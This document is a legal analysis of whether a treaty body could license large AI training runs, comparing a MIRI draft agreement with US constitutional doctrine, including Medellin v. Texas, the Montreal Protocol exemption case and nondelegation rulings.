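# Constitutional limits on delegating AI licensing power to an international body

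## What it means for a treaty body to license AI training

Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence would require a developer to get permission before training a large model. Governments already license many activities this way. For example, a company may not run a nuclear reactor or sell a new medicine until an authority has examined and approved its application. Unusually, some of the AI proposals would give the decision, or a share in it, to a body created by the agreement, outside any one country's government. Whether a state may hand over such a power is a question of constitutional law, and it arises differently in the United States, Germany and China.

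The case for international action starts with a company's ability to escape one country's rules by moving to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such relocation among the problems that are harder to solve without coordination, and lists constraints on national sovereignty among coordination's drawbacks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that set out verification or enforcement in detail, four of which include approval by an authority before training. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not legal or sovereignty problems. None of these proposals is law yet, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals to control computing power remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

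One of the four comes with a full treaty text. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. MIRI holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The researchers offer the text as an illustration, call its numbers guesses, and concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist. It is still a good test case because it is specific enough for a lawyer to ask who would sign what.

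The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform while adjusting a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can predict that confidently, and computation is easier to count.

Suppose a company wants to train a new language model from scratch with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, at a data centre in the United States, Germany or China. By the draft's figures, sixteen H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, the company's run would take sixteen chips about a year, or 800 chips about a week. Sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025, so 800 would cost about $25 million. That makes the company a serious developer, though far from the frontier, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about six times as much computation.

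### Licences and their neighbours

A licence (or approval) is a decision on a particular application, and the activity is unlawful without it. A treaty body, meaning any organ that an international agreement creates, has a licensing power if a company would break the law by training AI after the body rejected its application or never replied. This test distinguishes licensing from the other jobs the body might do.

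Standard-setting does not pass this test. A body that caps training at some number of FLOP, or publishes a list of permitted methods, makes a general rule, and a company can check its plans against the rule and start. Inspectors check whether the chips are where the company declared them and whether they run the declared code, but somebody else decides what to do about the findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on which many AI proposals draw, is mostly an inspector. It verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission license reactors. A treaty body could also certify a state's whole regulatory system, a design known as jurisdictional certification, in which case companies would never apply to it. Or it could give advice, which the recipient is free to ignore.

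In practice, the boundaries between setting standards, monitoring and licensing are less firm. American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless federal inspectors are on site, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for continuous monitoring of data centres. But the requirement also comes close to a licence, because a slaughterhouse must stop work if the inspector stays away. Similarly, a body that can change a general standard overnight can use it to decide a single case.

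### Binding a state and binding a company

A treaty is primarily a promise between states. Suppose the United States has promised to let nobody train a large model without a treaty body's approval, and a company starts a training run in Texas without that approval. The United States has then broken its promise, and the other parties may protest or retaliate. Whether the company has also broken the law depends on what American law, as distinct from the treaty, forbids it to do.

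States usually close this gap with legislation. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in 1998, and the amendments Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. In both cases, the rules that chemical companies had to obey were in American law.

A legislature could connect national law to a treaty body's decisions on AI training in several ways. It could set up a national licensing office and instruct it to refuse a licence whenever the treaty body objects. The company would then deal with a national official applying a national statute. The legislature could instead make it an offence to train without the treaty body's approval, so that the body's decisions would determine what domestic law prohibits. Or the treaty body's decisions could have direct domestic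 effect, which means that national courts and officials must apply them without any further national act. All three arrangements involve some international delegation, in which a state gives a treaty body authority to make decisions that bind the state or people within it. They differ in how much national law and official action comes between the body's decision and the company.

That distance matters because most of constitutional law concerns power over people. A constitution sets out who may make rules for them and who may apply those rules to a case, and it usually lets them challenge the results in court. Constitutions also regulate promises between governments, chiefly who may make them and with whose consent. But the legislature can still decline to carry out such a promise, leaving the state to face the consequences abroad. When an outside body's decision binds the company itself,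 that body is exercising a power that the constitution assigned to a domestic institution.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that international agreements do not generally replace national sovereignty, though they constrain how states exercise it. This is a fair description of a promise between governments, but a much less accurate one of a foreign veto over a particular company's project.

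The distinction also matters in practice. A national regulator has direct legal authority only over firms in its territory, whereas a multilateral body's comparative advantage is verification, as *Beyond Training* (2026) argues in the case of controls on the use of finished models. Because a treaty body has no police, somebody with national authority must eventually tell the company's engineers to stop, and national law must give that person grounds to do so.

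MIRI's own descriptions suggest a domestic regime of this kind. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the plan Barnett co-drafted as a set of measures that states implement at home and open to international verification, but the article on training reads rather differently.

### Who decides under the 2025 draft

The draft creates two organs. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, sets policy and adopts the budget, and it can act only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. Each Council member may veto the CTB's decisions. Other countries can join the agreement, but they get a Council seat only if the negotiators or the existing members give them one.

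The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. Runs below 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, need no approval. Runs between the two need approval and monitoring. The company's run is fifty times the lower figure and half the upper one, so it needs approval. It is eligible for ordinary approval only because the model is new. The ceiling for further training of an existing model is 10²³ FLOP, and the draft treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as further training. If the company had planned to use the same computation to improve an older open model, the run could not have received ordinary approval.

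Article IV then requires the state in which the company operates, not the company itself, to report the run to the CTB before it begins. The report contains all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. CTB staff examine the data under supervision, and the CTB can refuse the run if it does not get enough access. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then be physically present at the training facility. Both sides must approve in writing before training starts, and either may withhold approval or demand changes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this step in the same way. During the run, the CTB can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.

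| Decision | Who takes it | Can one Council member veto it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a run before it starts | US and Chinese inspectors at the site, both in writing | No provision for it |
| Refusing a run for lack of access to data | CTB | Yes |
| Pausing a run, or a whole class of runs | CTB | Yes |
| Letting a paused run resume | CTB, once it deems this safe | Yes |
| Letting a run resume after a state has found it above the thresholds and halted it | CTB | Yes |
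| Exempting activities such as safety evaluations or medical technology | CTB, if the Director-General deems them safe | Yes |
| Changing a FLOP threshold in an emergency | Director-General, for thirty days | Unclear during the thirty days; afterwards the change lapses unless the Council approves it |

Inspectors who represent two governments therefore make the central decision, whether to approve a run. The CTB can stop a run but cannot license one in the middle band on its own. Scher and colleagues call the inspectors "coalition authorities" in their overview, but the draft does not list them among its organs. Their power over the company nonetheless comes from the agreement, and their decision permits or forbids the run, so this is international approval in substance. It arguably poses a harder constitutional problem than approval by an international secretariat would, because an American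 company would need the signature of someone who answers to the Chinese government.

The inspectors must verify that the code uses only techniques on a list the CTB maintains, but Article IV of the draft does not make this the only ground for refusal or set a deadline for their answer.

The vetoes can also conflict. If the CTB pauses the company's run in Texas, the United States can apparently veto the pause. If the CTB later decides that the run may resume, China can apparently veto that. The draft has no rule for whether the run proceeds when the two members disagree, perhaps because the veto was meant almost entirely as a check on the CTB.

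The Director-General's emergency power has the most abrupt effect on a company, because it allows immediate changes to the thresholds where inaction would pose a security risk. If the Director-General lowered the Strict Threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP a day before the company's start date, a run that both inspectors had approved would now be above the limit. The change would need the Council's approval to last beyond thirty days. It is unclear whether a single member could cancel it sooner, because Article III gives each member a veto over CTB decisions in general but also provides that emergency changes remain in effect for thirty days.

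Appendix C of the draft, which sketches how states could work up to the full agreement, includes no weaker version of the licence. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and some information sharing, then notify each other before major training runs, then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. Approval of individual runs would begin only in the fourth stage, when the whole agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it.

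MIRI has published a second treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has an international agency rule on training runs, whereas the first draft gives two governments a hold on every run. A run counts as approved if the agency doesn't answer within thirty days. The agency's Executive Council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority, so the United States could be outvoted. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its writers as "not well-versed in international law", which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of either document, but the difference in design is still real.

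### Four questions about one training run

Among the proposals whose thresholds Koopmanschap and Barten list, only this draft would regulate the company's run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A treaty with a higher threshold would raise the same legal issues for a bigger developer. In each country, those issues are who decides, whom the decision binds, whether a national authority can override it, and who can challenge it in court.

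A company in the United States or China would need approval from its own government and the other's, while a company in Germany would need approval from two foreign governments. Germany would report the run and American and Chinese inspectors would travel to the German data centre, but no German official would have a vote. Germany could veto a CTB decision only if it had obtained a seat on the Council. The agreement could also be amended without Germany's consent, because amendments take effect once the Council's members agree on them.

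It is harder to say whom the decision binds. Most of Article IV binds states, with each party agreeing not to permit certain runs within its jurisdiction. The sentence on approval instead makes the inspectors' written consent a condition for training to begin, without specifying who must ensure that this condition is met. It can be read as another promise by the state to prevent unapproved training, or as a rule that the company must obey. A national court would have to choose between these readings, and in the United States the choice depends partly on whether the provision is self-executing, meaning enforceable without an implementing statute.

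While the agreement is in force, no national authority can lawfully override a refusal. The United States can veto the CTB's actions, but it cannot supply the missing Chinese signature. A government that let the company start anyway would risk a response from other states. The draft presumes that development outside its limits and without the CTB's authorisation aims at superintelligence, and it permits measures ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, military action against the hardware. To withdraw, a state must give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Finke, who expects states to prefer agreements with a plausible way out, recommends four months' notice.

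The company has almost no standing, because Article XI allows only states to raise a dispute. The state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain its actions within five days. If the dispute remains unresolved, the complaining state may take it to the Executive Council. If the Chinese inspector blocked an American company's training run, the company would have to persuade the US government to take up its case. The case could then go to the Council, where China holds one of the two seats and every decision requires consensus.

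A company refused by a national agency would be in a much stronger legal position. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the Administrative Procedure Act would require a US agency that licensed AI models to publish its substantive rules for comment and, under a 1983 precedent, to examine the relevant data and satisfactorily explain its actions. A company can ask a federal court to enforce those duties. The draft gives the company no equivalent recourse against a foreign inspector who declines to sign, and does not require the inspector to give reasons that a court could review.

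## When a treaty body's decision counts as law in the United States

Suppose the United States has ratified a treaty on AI training, and the treaty body refuses to approve a company's training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in Texas. Whether the company would break American law by starting anyway depends partly on whether American courts treat the treaty's terms as law. It also depends on whether they give the same force to the body's decision, which was made years after ratification and concerns a company that senators did not consider when they voted. Courts have given legal force to the terms of many treaties, but they have been much more reluctant to do so for later decisions by treaty bodies.

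### Treaties that need a statute

The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, alongside federal statutes. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court restated a distinction it first drew in 1829 between self-executing and non-self-executing treaties. A self-executing treaty becomes federal law as soon as the United States ratifies it. A non-self-executing treaty binds the United States in its relations with other countries, but courts cannot apply it to people and companies until Congress passes a statute to carry it out.

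Small differences in wording can decide whether a treaty is self-executing. The 1829 case concerned a treaty with Spain. Its English text said that Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall read this as a promise that Congress would confirm the grants later, so the courts had to wait for Congress to act. Four years later the Court saw the Spanish text for the first time. In that version the treaty confirmed the grants by its own force, and the Court held the treaty self-executing.

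Several appeals courts presume that even a self-executing treaty gives individuals no enforceable rights unless it expressly provides them, and Congress can override any treaty with a later statute. So if a treaty body approved the company's run and a US agency blocked it, the company could not count on using the treaty in court.

### Medellín v. Texas

José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, was on death row in Texas for his part in the murder of two teenagers in Houston in 1993. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, but they did not. He raised this too late under Texas procedure. Mexico brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had to review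 the convictions and sentences of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, even if state rules barred their claims as too late. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the ruling, but the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused to reopen Medellín's case.

Nobody disputed that the ruling bound the United States under international law, but six of the nine justices held that Texas did not have to obey it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for five of them. The United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over consular disputes in a separate protocol, but Roberts reasoned that this did not commit it to obey the court's decisions. That duty came from the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions. Roberts read those words as a commitment to act in future through the political branches.

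Chief Justice Roberts found support in the UN Charter's only remedy for noncompliance, which is for the other state to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If ICJ rulings were automatically law in American courts, the President and Congress could no longer choose not to comply, and the veto would serve no purpose. Medellín's side had also failed to identify any country that treats ICJ judgments as binding in its own courts.

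The President's memorandum failed for a related reason. The Senate had consented to these treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic effect of their own, so a President who gave them that effect while acting alone would be making law. Under the Constitution, that requires either a self-executing treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate, or a statute. Roberts added that the President could still comply with the treaties by any other lawful means.

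Roberts wrote in the decision that a treaty could give an international tribunal's judgments domestic effect if the arrangement was consistent with the Constitution, and that Congress could do the same by statute. One statute already requires American courts to enforce the money awards of certain investment tribunals as if a state court had issued them. A refusal to let a company train a model is closer to an injunction than to a money award, though, and Roberts noted that American courts do not generally enforce foreign injunctions, even against private parties.

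McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, reads the case as setting a clear-statement rule, under which courts will not find that the United States has given an international body binding domestic authority unless a treaty or statute plainly grants it. He agrees with the dissenting justices that this is stricter than the Court's usual test for self-execution, and he attributes the stricter test to the risks of international delegation. American presidents cannot appoint or dismiss most international officials, Congress cannot change their mandate on its own, and voters know little about what these officials do. His account of the result is persuasive, although Roberts denied requiring any special wording.

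The Court found no clear delegation, so it never had to decide whether the Constitution limits such delegations. McGinnis points out that American law already contained some. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, panels drawn from two countries made binding decisions on whether American companies could obtain extra duties on goods that Canadian and Mexican rivals sold below cost. McGinnis thinks those panels may well have been unconstitutional.

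### The methyl bromide exemptions

Two years before *Medellín*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had considered an international decision much closer to a licence. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned exemptions under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). The Protocol requires its parties to phase out several chemicals, including methyl bromide, a gas that growers inject into the soil to kill pests before planting. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for whatever amount the parties "decide to permit" for uses they agree are critical. Governments apply for these exemptions, and the parties rule on the applications at a meeting.

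In May 2002, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited American users to apply. Its biologists and economists reviewed the applications, and in February 2003 the United States asked the parties for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. Two international expert groups assessed every country's request. The parties deadlocked that November, so they held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, where they accepted that the United States had critical uses for 8,942 tonnes. They allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production and consumption, with the other 1,283 tonnes to come from existing stocks.

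The parties also attached conditions. A country was to authorise new production only if its stocks could not meet the need and it had already taken every technically and economically feasible step to reduce the use.

The EPA's rule of December 2004 kept to the agreed totals. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that it still broke the conditions because the EPA had authorised all 7,659 tonnes of new production without subtracting available stocks, let non-critical users draw on those stocks, and approved the full 8,942 tonnes without checking whether growers could manage with less. The EPA would not disclose how much methyl bromide the country held, but the record suggested at least as much as the entire allocation for 2005. On NRDC's reading, there might have been little reason to permit any new production.

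NRDC had a stronger legal argument than Medellín would later have, because it could rely on a federal statute. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA exempt methyl bromide only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". The Protocol allows exemptions only to the extent that its parties decide to permit them, and the parties had attached conditions to the exemptions they permitted. NRDC therefore argued that a rule ignoring those conditions exceeded the EPA's power under the Act.

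Judge Randolph, writing for the court, rejected the argument that "the Protocol" extended to later decisions under it. If the parties' decisions were law, then either Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body, or it had authorised changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. Randolph thought both possibilities raised serious constitutional questions, but declined to answer them. When a statute has two plausible readings and one would put its validity in serious doubt, American courts often avoid the constitutional question by adopting the other. Randolph found it "far more plausible" that Congress and the treaty had created a continuing political commitment among governments.

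Randolph gave several reasons for that reading. Nothing in the Protocol suggested that domestic courts had to apply the parties' decisions on how to run the exemption. The EPA had described the decisions as interpretations of the treaty, but he replied that the treaty contained no details about the exemption to interpret, so the parties were filling a gap. In contract law terms, they had made an "agreement to agree", which courts usually will not enforce. The parties' later behaviour also seemed to fit his reading, since they neither reprimanded the United States nor started the Protocol's non-compliance procedure when they met to set the exemptions for 2006, after the EPA's rule had taken effect.

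Randolph illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France agree to conserve fossil fuel. The treaty does not specify how. Later the countries' representatives meet at the United Nations and agree to lower the speed limit on major highways to 45 miles an hour. He wrote that nobody would think this agreement had changed American law.

The EPA therefore won. The court did not decide whether the agency's rule had departed from the parties' conditions, because such a departure would not have broken domestic law.

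Judge Edwards agreed with the result because the Protocol did not suggest that domestic courts must enforce these decisions, and the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous term in the treaty. He did not raise the constitutional concern. He insisted that the holding was narrow and stressed that the court had not considered a tribunal that settles disputes about what a treaty already requires. The Supreme Court considered one such tribunal, the ICJ, in *Medellín* and held that the treaties behind it did not make its judgments domestic law. The Court based that holding on its reading of those particular treaties, so another treaty could produce a different result.

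Edwards's distinction could matter for AI training. If a treaty body refuses a training run because it exceeds the treaty's computing limit, the body is applying a term that the Senate approved. If the treaty has no criteria for danger and the body refuses a run as too dangerous, the body is filling a gap, much as the parties did for methyl bromide.

### What the court held and what it only suggested

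The American Society of International Law's case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2007), reads the court as holding that certain decisions of the Protocol's parties are not "law" that the EPA must comply with under the Clean Air Act. It treats the court's comments on delegation and the separation of powers as dicta, meaning remarks that are not necessary to the result and do not bind later courts. *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post on the case, also notes that the court did not directly hold that Congress cannot delegate to international organisations. The constitutional concerns still affected the outcome because they gave Randolph a reason to prefer one reading of the statute.

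The court also left two practical questions unanswered. The first, raised in the case note, is whether the parties may attach conditions to an exemption or may only permit an amount. The second is what would have happened if the EPA had exceeded the agreed totals. Duncan Hollis, a lawyer for the US delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, argued in Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA*, a blog post from a week after the decision, that the court's reasoning would apparently let the EPA ignore the limits entirely. But the reasoning could also support the opposite conclusion. The Protocol's own text bans methyl bromide except where the parties decide to permit production, so if their decisions have no force in American law, perhaps the whole ban applies.

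An AI licensing treaty would have the same ambiguity. If the treaty itself prohibits training without approval, and a statute makes that prohibition law, the treaty body's refusal to approve a company's training only leaves an existing ban in place.

### Objections to the decision

Hollis's main criticism is that the court considered only two possibilities, that a decision is a political commitment or that it is a rule domestic courts must enforce. He proposed a third, that a decision can bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in an American court. The Supreme Court later treated the ICJ's ruling this way in *Medellín*. Hollis wrote that he had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the parties' decisions entirely lacked legal force. He also thought the parties' silence about the EPA's rule proved little, since they may have believed the United States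 was complying.

Hollis also rejected the constitutional dilemma. He thought an international decision does not need its own Senate vote if it draws its domestic authority from an existing treaty, a statute or the President's own powers. He feared that courts might apply the idea of a political commitment to other organisations' decisions, such as the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling or international aviation standards.

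The third possibility would not necessarily have let the court avoid the constitutional question. As John Knox pointed out in a comment on Hollis's post, the Clean Air Act limits the EPA to exemptions that are consistent with the Protocol. If the parties' decisions bind the United States under the Protocol, an exemption that violates them is hard to call consistent with the Protocol. The statute would then make the international obligation a domestic one.

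Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, criticizes both analogies. An ordinary agreement to agree, such as a letter of intent to sell land, binds neither side until they settle the terms, whereas the parties to the Protocol were already bound by a ban and had agreed on how to make exceptions to it. The speed-limit example is similarly weak because the imaginary treaty never mentioned speed limits, while the real one named methyl bromide and gave the parties the job of deciding exemptions. These objections seem right, and they weaken Randolph's claim that his reading was far more plausible, but they do not show that Congress could constitutionally give the parties such a power. Cotter argues that it could, because the quantity of one pesticide is the kind of detail that legislatures routinely leave to others. Permission to train an advanced AI model would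 be harder to describe as a detail.

### Adjustments, the harder case

The parties to the Protocol can also make another kind of later decision, called an adjustment, to tighten production limits or change their timing. Both sides in the NRDC case agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, and the court's reasoning would be much harder to apply to adjustments.

Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties must try to adopt adjustments by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt one, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries with special status under the treaty and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment is "binding on all Parties", including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice, and no country has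 to ratify it. Some adjustments change the treaty's wording. In 1995, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in an article on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant chemicals.

Congress then incorporated adjustments into American law. The ozone provisions of the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2021), define the Protocol as "including adjustments adopted by Parties thereto". Cotter notes that under another section, the stricter provision governs where the Act and the Protocol differ. Together, these sections appear to let a vote at an international meeting reduce how much American manufacturers may lawfully produce, even if the United States votes no.

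Randolph's arguments do not work well for adjustments. The treaty calls an adjustment binding, so it is not a political commitment. The treaty also sets out who decides, by what majority and when the decision takes effect, so an adjustment is not an agreement to agree. Knox concluded that, by the court's logic, adjustments must either be political commitments despite the treaty's words or raise the constitutional problems that the court had avoided.

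A judge might still look for a way to avoid them. The parties adopted their first adjustments in June 1990, five months before Congress passed the definition, so a court could read it as covering only changes Congress had been able to examine. But the definition contains no cut-off date, and Congress knew how to write one. Its later legislation on methyl bromide tied the EPA to the Protocol's phase-out schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". An open-ended reference looks a lot like delegation because Congress adopts whatever the parties may decide later, rather than a text it can already read.

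An AI statute could easily contain such an open-ended reference. Suppose the treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Congress bans training above the treaty limit, "including adjustments adopted by the parties". The company's run is lawful at that point. If the parties then lower the limit to 10²³, the run becomes illegal without another vote in Congress.

### The refused run, without and with a statute

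If Congress has passed no statute, federal law probably does not require the company to obey the refusal. A typical arms-control promise, that each state will not permit certain activities in its territory, calls on governments to act, much like the UN Charter's "undertakes to comply". The dispute rules in the 2025 draft agreement support the same reading, since only states can complain and the United States could block the final decision. The President could not make the refusal law by declaring it so, and would need authority from the Constitution or an existing statute to stop the company.

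The treaty's drafters could try to prevent this result by writing that no person may begin a covered training run without the treaty body's approval, and that the body's refusals have the force of federal law once the treaty is ratified. If two-thirds of the Senate consented to those terms, the treaty would contain the clear statement that was missing in *Medellín*. A court could no longer resolve the case by interpreting the treaty, and would have to decide whether the Constitution allows the arrangement.

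Suppose instead that Congress creates a US licensing agency and tells it by statute to issue licences "to the extent consistent with" the treaty. The agency licenses the run although the treaty body has refused it, and a public-interest group sues. The case would resemble NRDC's, and a court that followed the D.C. Circuit could hold that the refusal is not law and that the agency was free to disregard it. The group would have a stronger case if the treaty itself banned unapproved training, because it could rely on the ban instead of the refusal.

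The agency might instead deny the licence because of the treaty body's refusal. The company could then sue, arguing that a decision without legal force cannot justify the denial. Randolph's opinion would give it only limited help, because he accepted that the executive branch may make international agreements that constrain its own behaviour, within the limits of statutes and treaties. If Congress gave the agency discretion to consider international commitments, the agency could probably treat the refusal as a good reason to deny the licence. If the statute listed the permitted grounds for denial and the treaty body's refusal was not among them, the company should win.

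Congress could remove the doubt about self-execution by providing that the agency "shall deny a licence whenever the treaty body has refused approval". The denial would then come from an American agency under an American statute. But the company could argue that Congress had given a foreign body the power to decide its case, perhaps without even the intelligible principle that Congress must lay down when it delegates to an American agency. The court would have to rule on that argument, because a judge can avoid a constitutional question by interpretation only if the statute has another plausible meaning, and this one does not.

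## The nondelegation doctrine and foreign decision-makers

The company's argument would start from Article I, which gives Congress all the federal government's legislative powers. The Supreme Court reads it as also forbidding Congress to delegate those powers, a rule called the nondelegation doctrine. Congress can still leave a good deal of discretion to the people who carry out its laws. Since *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Court has allowed this as long as Congress gives them an intelligible principle to follow.

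Suppose Congress has told a US agency to deny a licence whenever the treaty body refuses approval, and the company is challenging the denial of its 5 × 10²³ FLOP run. It could argue as follows:

1. Whoever decides which training runs are safe enough to permit is making or applying policy that binds people in the United States.
2. Only Congress, or someone whom Congress may lawfully empower, can do that.
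3. Congress may not lawfully empower a treaty body, which is outside the US government.
4. The treaty body's refusal therefore cannot determine whether the company gets a licence.

Almost everyone would agree that power over the company must come from Congress or from someone Congress may empower. They disagree about how much guidance Congress must give, whether it may give the power to foreigners, and whether the treaty body makes policy at all when Congress has specified in advance what happens if the body refuses a license.

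### How much guidance Congress must give

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) considered a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers pay for it. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue, and each carrier owes that share of its revenue. For the first quarter of 2022, the share was 25.2%. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, asked the FCC to set it at zero, arguing that Congress had given the agency a power to tax without real limits.

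Six justices upheld the scheme. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority, in enough detail for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed. The statute told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which she read as setting a maximum as well as a minimum. Collecting far more than the subsidies required would not follow that instruction. The statute also named the groups that should benefit and limited the subsidies to services that were essential, affordable and widely used.

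The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit on what an agency could collect. Kagan replied that a cap of $5 trillion would meet this demand but leave the agency free to do almost anything, whereas standards without numbers might constrain it tightly.

The Court has struck down only two statutes for lack of guidance, both in 1935. One let the President ban certain shipments of petroleum without giving him any criterion for deciding when. The other let him approve codes of conduct for trades and industries across the country, with little guidance beyond the general aim of reviving the economy. But the Court has let agencies regulate broadcasting in the "public interest" and set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health".

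By this standard, Congress could easily write a valid licensing statute for an American agency. It could tell the agency to refuse to license any training run that poses an unreasonable risk to public safety, considering the computation involved, the methods and the developer's safeguards. The Court expects more guidance when an agency can affect the whole economy than when it settles a narrow technical matter, so a statute covering every large AI developer should probably define the risks it covers.

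Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, called Congress's instructions to the FCC little more than a blank check and noted that the fund's spending had nearly doubled since 1998 after inflation. But he applied the intelligible principle test and did not ask the Court to replace it in this case. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, suggests that the test survived because the Court had already restrained agencies in other ways, for example by no longer deferring to their readings of ambiguous statutes. Such restraints would offer less protection if Congress delegated power to an international body, because American courts can correct an American agency that misreads a statute but have no authority over a treaty body.

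MIRI's 2025 draft agreement does not limit inspectors to listed grounds when they decide whether to approve training. That discretion would raise a nondelegation problem even if Congress gave it to Americans. If Congress made the inspectors' signatures a condition of training and said nothing more, a company could compare the statute to the petroleum law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. The government could answer that courts read a broad power in light of the statute around it, and that preventing superintelligence is a clear enough purpose. The statute would be safer from this challenge if Congress wrote the grounds for refusal into it.

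### Whether an outsider can receive the power

Clearer guidance from Congress may not save a delegation to a recipient that Congress may not empower. In a separate opinion in *Consumers' Research*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained the intelligible principle test on the ground that an official who follows such a principle is executing a law Congress wrote, and executive power belongs to the President and his subordinates. If Congress gives the official no principle, he is legislating, which only Congress may do.

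This explanation works for American officials, but it is hard to extend to a Chinese inspector at a data centre in Texas. Even if the statute sets a precise standard, the inspector is not exercising the President's power, because the President can neither direct nor dismiss him.

The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of private companies in 2013. Congress had told Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to write performance standards jointly with a federal agency, with binding arbitration if they disagreed. The court held that Congress cannot give regulatory power to a private company, even with an intelligible principle to guide it. The Supreme Court reversed the decision two years later because it considered Amtrak part of the government, noting that the government controlled Amtrak's board, supervised its operations and set its goals. The treaty body in the 2025 draft would not easily pass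 that test, because the United States would share control of it with China.

The rule against private delegates goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because private producers' interests are often adverse to those of the people they would regulate. A treaty body is not a private business, but the same worry applies quite well to an inspector who answers to a rival government, and less well to an international secretariat with no stake in which country's companies succeed.

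Congress then tried again to regulate the coal industry. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the agency.

*Consumers' Research* shows how far an agency may rely on such help. The FCC had appointed a private company, owned by an association of carriers, to run the fund. Each quarter, the company estimated the fund's expenses and added up the carriers' revenue forecasts, and the FCC used these figures to set what carriers owed. The challengers said the agency was rubber-stamping the company's work.

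Kagan considered the company a mere adviser. The FCC appointed its board and approved its budget. The company could not make policy and had to ask the FCC for guidance if the rules were unclear. Anyone it wronged could have the FCC consider the matter afresh. She added that it did not matter how often the FCC changed the company's figures, because they could not take effect without the FCC's consent, "regardless of how freely given".

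An AI treaty could let the treaty body examine a company's code and data and recommend that the United States refuse a training run, while leaving the decision to an American agency. The agency could follow every recommendation for years without creating a constitutional problem, as long as it had the authority to disagree. It would need enough access to the treaty body's evidence to use that authority, and the company should be able to ask the agency for a fresh decision. The treaty body would not have to be subordinate in other respects, and its staff could work for all the parties, because their recommendations would have no legal effect in the United States.

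If a rule required the agency to deny the licence whenever the treaty body refused, the agency would issue the denial but could not decide otherwise.

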